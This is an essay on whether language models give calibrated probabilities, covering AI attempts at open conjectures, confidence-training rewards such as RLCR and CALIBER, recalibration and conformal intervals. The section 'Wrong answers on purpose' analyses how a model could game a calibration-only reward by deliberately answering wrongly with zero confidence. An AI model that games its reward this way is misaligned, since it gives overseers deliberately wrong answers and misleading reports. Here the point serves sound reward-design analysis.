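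The attempts were also open-ended, and a success probability has no definite meaning without a budget and a stopping rule. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much effort went into each conjecture, and they acknowledge that the original list assumed several weeks of work instead of one or two sessions. If the model spent longer on the conjectures it had rated highly, that would have improved the ranking. A larger budget might have produced more solutions, but matching the forecasts would have required about six times as many.

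### How often do models settle conjectures?

Larger collections give a better idea of the success rates a forecaster should expect. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave all 200 conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unsolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and finally to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

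*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences, which an earlier team took from an online encyclopedia and wrote in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 conjectures that Bloom considered the most interesting and difficult of the open Erdős problems. A model succeeds on either benchmark by proving a conjecture or its negation in Lean. The table shows the best result for each benchmark and budget.

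| Conjectures | Number | Solved | Proofs | Disproofs | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent papers, up to three attempts | 200 | 125 (62.5%) | 55 | 70 | Another copy of the model |
| Integer sequences, $50 each | 492 | 147 (30%) | – | – | Lean |
| Integer sequences, $200 each | 100 | 44 (44%) | – | – | Lean |
| Erdős problems, one attempt at $300 | 68 | 2 (3%) | 1 | 1 | Lean |
| Erdős problems, all attempts | 68 | 5 (7%) | 3 | 2 | Lean |

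The success rates range from 3% to 62.5%, depending on the reference class. A mean forecast of 61.7% was far too high for the conjectures in geometric analysis, but it would have matched the rate of candidate solutions on the recent papers.

That highest rate is also the least certain. Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to check the solutions. A new copy of the model accepted 84% of them, and counting only those would lower the rate to 52.5%. Some of the counterexamples also depend on careless wording. One number theory conjecture failed for the trivial group, which has a single element, and another conjecture failed for a graph with a single point. Whoever posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases.

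Adamczewski found that spending ten times as much on a conjecture raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. The Lean requirement lowers the rate, because a model may find a proof but fail to formalise it. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's 18-page disproof of one Erdős conjecture grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra tried most of the Erdős problems more than once. It settled problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. On 56 other conjectures, 172 attempts settled none of them. The budgets varied, so these frequencies are rough, but they suggest that success depends much more on the problem than on luck within a run. A good forecaster would therefore need to give different problems different probabilities.

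OpenAI's October 2026 release provides a success rate for a much larger set of problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions. Explicit counterexamples made up 21%, but the share of disproofs may be higher because a general argument can also refute a conjecture.

### More disproofs than one might expect

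Disproofs made up 56% of the candidate solutions for the recent papers, even though people usually state a conjecture because they think it is true. They also made up roughly half of the solutions on the 100 integer-sequence conjectures, according to Adamczewski's charts for three of the models. Many of the sequence conjectures describe a pattern in the early terms that later breaks. For example, one conjecture was that the number of ways to write $n$ in a certain form equals 1 only when $n$ is 1, 4 or 6, but a model found that it also equals 1 at $n = 51{,}156$.

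Counterexamples are often easier to find than proofs, so these figures do not show that half of all conjectures are false. In the study of recent papers, counterexamples outnumbered proofs by 64 to 44 in the first two passes, but proofs led by 11 to 6 in the third, when only the harder conjectures remained. Similarly, 14 of the 20 most expensive solutions for the integer sequences were proofs, including the top five.

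We can infer little about how many of the 200 recent conjectures are true from the models' 55 candidate proofs and 70 candidate disproofs. If all of these are right, at least 27.5% of the conjectures are true as written and at least 35% are false, but the remaining 37.5% could be either. Suppose that 120 are true, and that the models solve 45% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. They would then produce 54 proofs and 72 disproofs, close to the observed numbers. But we would see nearly the same result if only 80 were true and the models solved 69% of the true ones and 58% of the false ones.

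Someone forecasting whether a conjecture is true would also need to know whether the question is about the literal statement or the intended one. It might be reasonable to give the intended statement a probability of 90% and the literal one 50%.

### Truth probabilities

The probabilities so far are all success probabilities. Khaitan and colleagues asked the model how likely it was to settle each conjecture, but not whether it expected to prove or disprove it. For example, the model gave itself a 55% chance of settling a conjecture about how large certain bubble-like surfaces can be. It then disproved the conjecture by constructing surfaces that exceed the proposed limit. We can't infer from the 55% whether the model had expected the conjecture to be true.

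None of the other studies in the table asked for truth probabilities either. Jenne and colleagues had a small model rate how feasible a near-term solution was, which is again a forecast of success. These studies therefore provide no data on whether models' truth probabilities for open conjectures are calibrated. Asking a model about a conjecture after it has been settled is a poor substitute, because the model may have read the answer.

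In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal exercise by an AI company, three models answered the question of whether P equals NP. One chose "no" and two chose "I don't know". GPT-5.4 wrote that many experts believe P and NP are different, but it chose "I don't know" because nobody has a proof. That answer fits either a 50% or a 99% probability that they are different, so we could never score it.

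The complexity theorist Ryan Williams has published an estimate of 20% for the probability that P equals NP. A 2018 post on the blog Computational Complexity called this "nearly 20% too high", which implies a probability close to zero. Both writers knew the field well and so had largely the same evidence, and we can't yet say who judged it better.

We can still check such probabilities for coherence when someone settles a related question. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says, roughly, that solving a standard type of logic puzzle in the worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. If P equals NP, this hypothesis is false. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of it. For anyone who accepts a disproof and learns nothing else from it, coherence requires

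$$P(\text{P = NP} \mid \text{hypothesis false}) = \frac{P(\text{P = NP})}{P(\text{hypothesis false})}.$$

A researcher who had given 5% to P = NP and 20% to the failure of the hypothesis should raise her probability of P = NP to 25% if the hypothesis is disproved. The rise would be smaller if the disproof also contained evidence against P = NP, such as a barrier to faster algorithms.

### Expectations and outcomes in 2026

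AI systems helped to settle several famous conjectures in 2026, so we can compare the outcomes with what people had expected.

| Conjecture | Earlier expectation | Record of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Generally believed true | Written afterwards | False |
| Jacobian | Opinion divided | From a model unaware of the outcome | False in three or more dimensions |
| Polynomial Hirsch | Opinion divided | Written afterwards | False |
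| Riemann hypothesis | 92% | Forecast from December 2024 | True |

The unit distance conjecture limits how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that mathematicians had generally believed it and that OpenAI's counterexample in May surprised them. This is the clearest case of a wrong expectation, but nobody's numerical probability for the conjecture is on record.

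The Jacobian conjecture says that if a function built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, which means it never folds or crushes space around any point, then another polynomial function reverses it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample in three dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open.

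In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that they were divided and that no counterexample existed. The second claim was out of date, so knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced the first. But Claude's impression of what mathematicians believed is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

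In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of a polyhedron with $n$ faces in $d$ dimensions are connected by a path of at most $n-d$ edges. Lipton (2010), in *guessing the truth*, recalls that people believed this for a very long time, until Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010. Researchers then turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in $n$ and $d$ limits the number of edges. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some researchers expected this to be true and some false, but most "would not wager on either option". OpenAI's models disproved it in November. The smallest polyhedron in their construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, so nobody could have found it by checking small cases.

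Only the Riemann hypothesis has a dated probability. In *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, the forecasting site Metaculus combined 63 forecasts into a 92% probability that the hypothesis would be proved true if anyone settled it by 2100. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the November proof, also by Alpöge, runs to 17 million lines of code.

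In October 2025, a small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave an 86% chance that there would be no proof by its deadline. This is a forecast of whether a proof will be found in time, so it does not conflict with the 92%. It now looks too pessimistic, although the market counts only a proof published in a prestigious journal.

If we roughly convert the verbal reports into probabilities, with 90% for "generally believed" and 50% for "divided", the four forecasts have a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Without the unit distance conjecture, the score would be 0.17. The score depends too heavily on that one case, and on the numbers we chose, to show whether mathematicians are overconfident.

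Famous cases are a biased sample, so adding more of them would not solve the problem. A conjecture becomes famous partly by resisting proof, and journalists give more attention to surprising outcomes. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the reporting of AI results: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The sample also includes only conjectures that someone has settled, and false ones may be easier to settle than true ones.

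That last effect can make well-calibrated experts look overconfident. Suppose mathematicians give 90% to each of 1,000 conjectures, and exactly 900 are true. AI systems then prove 5% of the true ones and disprove 50% of the false ones, which are easier to settle because a single counterexample is enough. That gives 45 proofs and 50 disproofs. Fewer than half of the settled conjectures are true, even though the experts' 90% was correct for the full set.

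## Can models be trained to give better probabilities?

Reasoning models learn mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. A correct answer gets 1 whether the model states 30% confidence or 99%, so training never corrects the stated number. This reward also encourages guessing, because a model with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. Mehul Damani, who helped develop a remedy, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that the standard approach "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

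### A reward that depends on the stated probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a squared error, as in the Brier score, from the usual reward. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The new reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

A correct answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$. At 90% confidence that means a gain of 0.99 or a loss of 0.81, and at 50% a gain of 0.75 or a loss of 0.25. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

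$$p(2q-q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The average reward is largest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. That average is then $p^2$, which is higher for answers more likely to be right. A model choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance would average 0.36 from the first and 0.09 from the second.

Damani and colleagues note that $p$ is a probability for a predictor with limited information or computing power, so for a mathematics problem it expresses logical uncertainty. In practice, $p$ is the share of correct answers among those the model cannot tell apart, with the training problems as the reference class.

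### Wrong answers on purpose

If the reward measured only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence. Without the correctness term, the reward is $-(q-c)^2$, which averages $-p(1-p)$ when the model states the true probability $p$ that its answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then averages −0.24, while an answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0. With the correctness term included, the first answer averages 0.36 and the second still gets 0.

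This protection depends on the size of the penalty. If the squared error counted double, the average reward would be $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model would then earn more reward by giving an absurd answer to a hard problem than by giving its best guess.

The log loss, which language models minimise when they learn to predict text, also rewards true probabilities but fails here. Subtracting it from the correctness reward gives an average of

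$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative for every answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the Brier term's success to its bounded size, since a squared error can't exceed 1. As the doubled penalty shows, the bound helps only if the correctness reward is large enough to match it.

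### What the Brier term achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 15,000 mathematics problems using a method they call RLCR. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states its confidence. The last column of the table shows the average over five sets of questions on other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other subjects |
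|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Correctness reward only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after 500 example analyses | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The correctness reward lowered the ECE on mathematics, but only because the model got more answers right. Its ECE of 0.26 is close to its error rate of 27%, and its AUROC is below 0.5, so it must have given nearly every answer a probability close to 100%. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate classifier did as well on ECE and ranked the answers better, but it requires training and running a second model of the same size. The version of RLCR that began with example analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 had the best calibration, but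 it was seven percentage points less accurate than plain RLCR on other subjects.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than asking for an analysis did. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

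### CALIBER: one probability before reasoning and one after

RLCR trains only the answer probability. Finlay and colleagues, at Cohere Labs, designed CALIBER to train the success probability as well. Training on a problem works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts. In each, it states a confidence, reasons, answers, and states a second confidence.
2. A program marks every answer.
3. The target for the first confidence is the share of attempts that were correct.
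4. The target for the second confidence is 1 if that attempt was correct and 0 if not.
5. Each attempt earns a reward for correctness and for using the right format, and loses the squared error of both confidences.

Suppose that eight of ten attempts at 952 − 55 give the correct answer, 897. The first target is 0.8 for all ten attempts, while the second is 1 for the eight correct attempts and 0 for the other two. Training the first confidence on single results would lead to the same ideal value of 0.8, because that value minimizes the average squared error, but the signal would be noisier. Training the second on the success rate would be more harmful, because the model would get the highest reward for stating 80% even after working that contained an obvious mistake.

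The first confidence was hard to train. The training method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, and these all share one target. If the first confidence barely varies between attempts, the model gets little signal about it. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained only the first confidence for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

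They used 30,000 problems with numerical answers and tested the second confidence on 1,000 others. The table compares CALIBER with RLCR and with simplified versions of two rival methods, DCPO and CoCA. DCPO trains a single confidence, given after the answer, on a mixture of the two targets. CoCA has the model state its confidence only before reasoning.

| Method | ECE, 7B | Brier, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | Brier, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
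|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| CoCA | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| DCPO | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

On the smaller model, CALIBER's ECE was 52.5% below that of the best rival, but the Brier score improved by only 4%, so the probabilities became only somewhat more useful. On the larger model, CALIBER, DCPO and RLCR were about equally good. CoCA's ECE there was also very low, but its Brier score was no better than that of a forecaster who always states the average accuracy. Finlay and colleagues picked the best of several saved versions of each model using the same 1,000 test problems, so every method's scores are probably slightly too good.

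They made no further selection for their tests on other subjects, so those tests are fairer. The table gives the ECE on difficult science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions.

| Questions | Correctness only, 7B | Best rival, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | Correctness only, 30B | Best rival, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
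| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of the six comparisons. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the ECE on these subjects was higher in all six. On the mathematics problems, however, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped. A low ECE did not always mean that the probabilities were informative. On GPQA, the smaller model's Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by always stating its average accuracy of 38%.

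### Rewarding steps, reading tokens and marking one's own work

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains confidence partway through the reasoning. Its method, RLCM, stops the model at several points, makes it answer repeatedly at each one, and counts how often it is right. A small classifier estimates this success rate from the network's last internal layer at each point. The model receives a bonus equal to the classifier's average estimate at points where at least half the answers were right, minus its average estimate at the other points.

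This bonus is largest when the confidences are 1 and 0, so it does not itself reward true probabilities. The classifier learns those separately by minimising log loss. The bonus encourages the model to reason in ways that make good and bad points easier to tell apart. Much of the benefit came from using intermediate points in the reasoning. On the AIME 2024 competition, applying a Brier penalty at those points instead of only at the end cut the ECE from 0.224 to 0.064, and replacing the penalty with the margin bonus lowered it only to 0.061. The margin bonus helped more on AIME 2025, where it cut the ECE from 0.171 to 0.123.

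Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, read confidence from the model's output probabilities. They add two tokens to its vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. Where the model would normally write a number, their method, CREDO, takes the probability of the "high" token as a share of the two:

$$q = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}.$$

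A model that writes its confidence as text tends to use only a few numbers, and the reward scores only the number it happened to write. CREDO's confidence varies continuously with the network's parameters, so training can adjust them directly to reduce the squared error. On mathematics, CREDO produced 372 distinct confidence values and RLCR produced 15.

Like DCPO, CREDO trains its confidence on an equal mixture of whether the answer is correct and how often the model solves the problem. This makes the training signal less noisy but biases the confidence. Fan and colleagues show that, with eight attempts per problem, the ideal output under this training is about 56% of the probability that the particular answer is correct plus 44% of the probability that the model solves the problem. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time but a particular answer is detectably wrong, the ideal output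 for that answer is 35% instead of 0.

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation instead of rewards. The model attempts problems, then trains on its correct solutions. It also trains on all its attempts, right and wrong, each followed by a question asking whether the answer is correct and the true reply, "yes" or "no". Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the total it gives to "yes" and "no". This training minimises log loss, which also produces calibration in the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues.

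The table shows how each method changed accuracy and ECE compared with training the same model only for correct answers.

| Method and model | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, code | ECE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1% → 61.8% | 0.130 → 0.091 | 38.0% → 38.9% | 0.130 → 0.051 |
| CREDO, Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 75.2% | 0.199 → 0.103 | 58.1% → 60.0% | 0.182 → 0.064 |
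| EPICAR, Qwen3-8B | 49.5% → 49.8% | 0.179 → 0.131 | 45.1% → 45.9% | 0.066 → 0.059 |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows, because the questions differ and EPICAR's figures for code include a later correction. Even for a single method, RLCR, ECE on mathematics varied widely with the setting. It was 0.03 in Finlay and colleagues' test of the 30-billion-parameter model, 0.16 in Fan and colleagues' test, and 0.19 in Wang and colleagues' test, which included problems from harder competitions.

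A simpler method, attaching a separate classifier to a model trained only for correctness, also did well. When Fan and colleagues tested it, its ECE on mathematics was 0.106, compared with 0.094 for CREDO in the same run. CREDO's advantage was larger on code, where its ECE was 0.052 and the simpler method's was 0.125.

Training a model for accuracy and calibration together can also improve one while worsening the other. Wang and colleagues found that this generally happened when they changed the weight of a Brier penalty. One way to avoid this is to train the reasoning first and the confidence afterwards, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls two-stage training.

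### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its probabilities using a set of marked answers. Temperature scaling divides the log odds of each probability by a fitted number $T$:

$$q' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log odds back into a probability. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. Platt scaling has a second fitted number, so it can also move 0.5.

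Both corrections normally keep the answers in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Training can improve the ranking because it changes what the network computes about each answer.

Temperature scaling is also limited when a model is usually wrong, because it can lower high confidences only towards 50%. Yeom and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B, which solved 13% of their problems, and the ECE fell only from 0.50 to 0.38.

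*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions to compare recalibration with training. Scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, and scaling with a temperature that varied with the question cut it to 0.166. Training with the same reward as RLCR cut it to 0.036. After either kind of scaling, more than half of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%, compared with 3% after training.

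### Harder and unfamiliar problems

CREDO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on new problems like those in its training set, compared with 0.09 for training only for correctness. On the harder 2026 AIME problems, the errors were 0.17 and 0.39. Calibration training helped on both sets, but the error was still larger on AIME. Some of the AIME error may be due to chance, because the competition has only 30 problems.

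Models trained to assess themselves on hard problems can be underconfident on easier ones. Yeom and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B self-assessment training on competition-style problems, about half of which it solved, and then tested it on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. It got 89% right, but its ECE was 0.36, compared with 0.22 without the training. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.11 of the 0.36, so the model was mostly underconfident. Its discrimination still improved, with AUROC rising from 0.68 to 0.72. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that discrimination carried over from trivia to arithmetic better than calibration did.

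Calibration also carried over between mathematics and code, though better from code to mathematics than the reverse. CREDO trained on code had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, close to the 0.103 from training on mathematics. CREDO trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.138 on code, about twice the 0.064 from training on code. Models trained only for correctness were much worse calibrated, with an ECE above 0.3 in each direction.

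RLCR's probabilities also became less coherent on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues collected different answers to the same question, at most one of which could be right, and added up the model's average confidence in each. The totals stayed close to 1 on questions like those in training but often exceeded 1 on others. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that recent calibration training still leaves models overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question.

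None of these studies tested proofs or open conjectures. The test closest to open problems in its low success rate was SimpleQA, where CALIBER's smaller model answered only 5% of questions correctly. If that model was overconfident throughout, its ECE implies a mean confidence of about 35%. Finlay and colleagues also scored only the confidence the model stated after reasoning, so their comparisons do not show whether the training improved success probabilities, which someone choosing among open problems would need.

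## How do the two kinds of probability compare?

Training can bring a language model's probabilities closer to observed frequencies, but it does not give us a prior we can read. A probabilistic numerical method starts from a written prior, and several other differences in the table follow from this difference.

| | Probabilistic numerical method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Someone chooses it and writes it down | Training creates it, and nobody can read it directly |
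| What the probability is conditional on | The prior and the computed values | Everything in the prompt, and any working |
| Reference class for calibration | Functions drawn from the prior, or a set of test problems | A set of test questions |
| Effect of more computation | Narrows the distribution, if a Gaussian prior stays fixed | Often improves accuracy, but need not narrow the uncertainty |
| Guarantee | Calibration on average over the prior | None without marked examples |
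| Range | Integrals, differential equations, linear systems and similar problems | Any question that one can put into words |

### Inferring a prior from behaviour

When a prior is written down, we can work out in advance where its error bars will fail. The Brownian prior, for instance, is bound to give error bars that are too wide for smooth curves. With a language model, we have to infer from its answers where its probabilities fail.

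Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave language models up to 49 points from a random function and asked for its value at a new point. They drew the functions from known Gaussian processes, so they could compare the models with a method that used the right prior. With enough points, the models' errors were often nearly as small as that method's. The researchers then calculated how probable the models' predictions would be under various priors. The predictions were most probable under a prior whose functions, like Brownian paths, have no defined slope at any point.

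However, rough priors have an advantage in this test because they allow a wide range of values. They fitted best even when the predictions came from a Gaussian process with a smooth prior. After a correction for this advantage, smoother priors sometimes fitted the language models better. Further training on smooth functions also moved the models' predictions towards smooth priors, so an estimate for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

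The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points on a curve and asked for its height at other points. Naming the right family of curves improved the predictions, and naming a wrong one made them worse. A numerical method's answers also depend on its prior, but that prior is stated explicitly.

### More evidence and less confidence

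If a Gaussian prior stays fixed, a new value never increases the variance, and the order of the values makes no difference. Lei and Cooper revealed points one at a time to language models and to a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process became steadily more certain, while the models' confidence, measured by token probabilities, fell at first and then recovered.

Losing confidence is not always a mistake. Someone who gives a conjecture 90% and then finds a gap in the main argument for it may reasonably drop to 60%. A numerical method can also become less certain if it refits its scale. For example, after the misleading estimate of 0 ± 0 for the integral of $\sin^2(4\pi x)$, evaluating the function at one more point, 0.125, would widen the error bar.

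The models' sensitivity to order is harder to defend. They could make different predictions from the same set of points when the order changed, while the Gaussian process ended in the same state regardless of order. Lei and Cooper asked for immediate answers, so models that reason in writing first may do better.

### How often intervals contain the answer

The two traditions can be compared most closely on the coverage of their intervals. Numerical methods produce intervals that are sometimes too wide and sometimes too narrow, whereas language models' intervals are usually too narrow.

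*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). The researchers asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for intervals in powers of ten. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Raising the target from 90% to 99% increased GPT-4o-mini's coverage only from 63% to 64%.

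Larger and newer models also give intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. On the forecasting questions in *QuantSightBench* (2026), 90% intervals from Gemini 3.1 Pro contained the outcome 79.1% of the time and those from GPT-5.4 75.3%, and no model reached 90%. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. If the errors followed a normal distribution, even the best of these intervals would need to be more than three times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

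More reasoning effort made the intervals somewhat wider but did not significantly change their coverage. The wording of the questions may explain part of the shortfall in coverage. At least one question asked for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey figure usually describes only the sampling error, so a model could reasonably have given a much narrower range.

All these questions concern facts about the world. Calculating the number of pennies requires knowing the area of Pennsylvania, so the uncertainty is only partly logical. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) ran the closest test on computed quantities in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would work out which variables in a dataset influence which others. To get the correct answers, they ran each algorithm 100 times on resampled versions of 13 datasets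 and averaged the results.

The models' ranges contained the average 15.9% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.4%, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random. Random ranges are a poor standard because they can be wide enough to contain many answers by luck. A range between two random points on a scale from 0 to 1 covers a third of the scale on average. Venkatesh and colleagues compared coverage with these random ranges rather than with a target such as 95%, so their result shows that the models predicted badly but doesn't measure how well calibrated they were.

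No one seems to have published a test of the intervals that language models put around integrals or the solutions of differential equations. There is strong evidence that models' intervals are too narrow when they estimate facts, but the evidence for computations is indirect.

### Conformal prediction

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses questions with known answers to decide how much wider the intervals should be. It works as follows for a target coverage of $1-\alpha$:

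1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers $y_i$, and ask the model for an interval from $L_i$ to $U_i$ for each.
2. Measure how far each answer lies outside its interval, $s_i = \max(L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i)$. This is negative if the answer lies inside.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest, and take the one in position $k = \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
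4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that distance.

Suppose we have 19 marked questions and want 90% coverage. Then $k = 18$, so we use the second-largest distance. If that distance is 3 powers of ten, we widen each interval by that much at both ends, so $10^4$ to $10^6$ becomes $10^1$ to $10^9$. The widened interval for a new question misses the answer only if that question's distance is larger than the one we chose. If the new question resembles the old ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It therefore falls in the first 18 places 90% of the time.

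On 500 test questions, the corrected intervals had close to the right coverage at every level. Epstein and colleagues also scored each interval by adding its width to a penalty for missing the answer. At the 99% level, this score fell by more than half for all three models, so the better coverage outweighed the extra width. Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each interval in proportion to its original width, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases.

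The method's guarantee holds however the model produced its intervals, as long as the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This condition fails if, for example, the new questions are harder. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the intervals can be too wide for easy questions and too narrow for hard ones.

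A related correction, setting a confidence threshold, can fail badly when the questions change. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. The paper used English requests to set a threshold above which at least 95% of answers would be right. The same threshold met that target in only eight of 51 other combinations of language and region.

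For open conjectures, the marked examples would have to be settled conjectures, which are often easier, so the assumption would probably fail. A finite interval with a 99% guarantee also requires at least 99 marked examples.

Conformal prediction can correct a numerical method's error bars in the same way, using a sample of similar problems instead of the prior. Brom and Weigang note that Snell and Griffiths recast conformal prediction in 2025 as a form of Bayesian quadrature.

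### Do the probabilities obey the axioms?

A numerical posterior is a single distribution, so the probabilities we read from it always fit together. For the integral of $e^x$ from 0 to 1, the Brownian posterior gives 34% to a value below 1.7 and 66% to a value above it. These sum to 1, even though the error bar behind them was much too wide. (As with the digits of π, a reasoner who knew every theorem would instead give 0% and 100%.)

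Coherent error bars can also be too narrow. Hennig and colleagues drew a function from a rough prior and integrated it using a much smoother prior. Every probability obeyed the axioms, but the method was strongly overconfident.

A language model usually answers related questions separately, so its answers can be inconsistent. Li, He and Li (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Calibration*, using 160 items that each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In one type of item, the labels were that a sentence implied a second sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, without written reasoning, whether a given label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply.

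The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. The sum was off by an average of 0.29 for Qwen's token probabilities, 0.12 for its stated probabilities and 0.06 for Jev's probabilities. Qwen rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, going by its token probabilities. On average, its token probabilities summed to less than 1 and its stated probabilities to more than 1, so part of the incoherence comes from how we obtain the probabilities.

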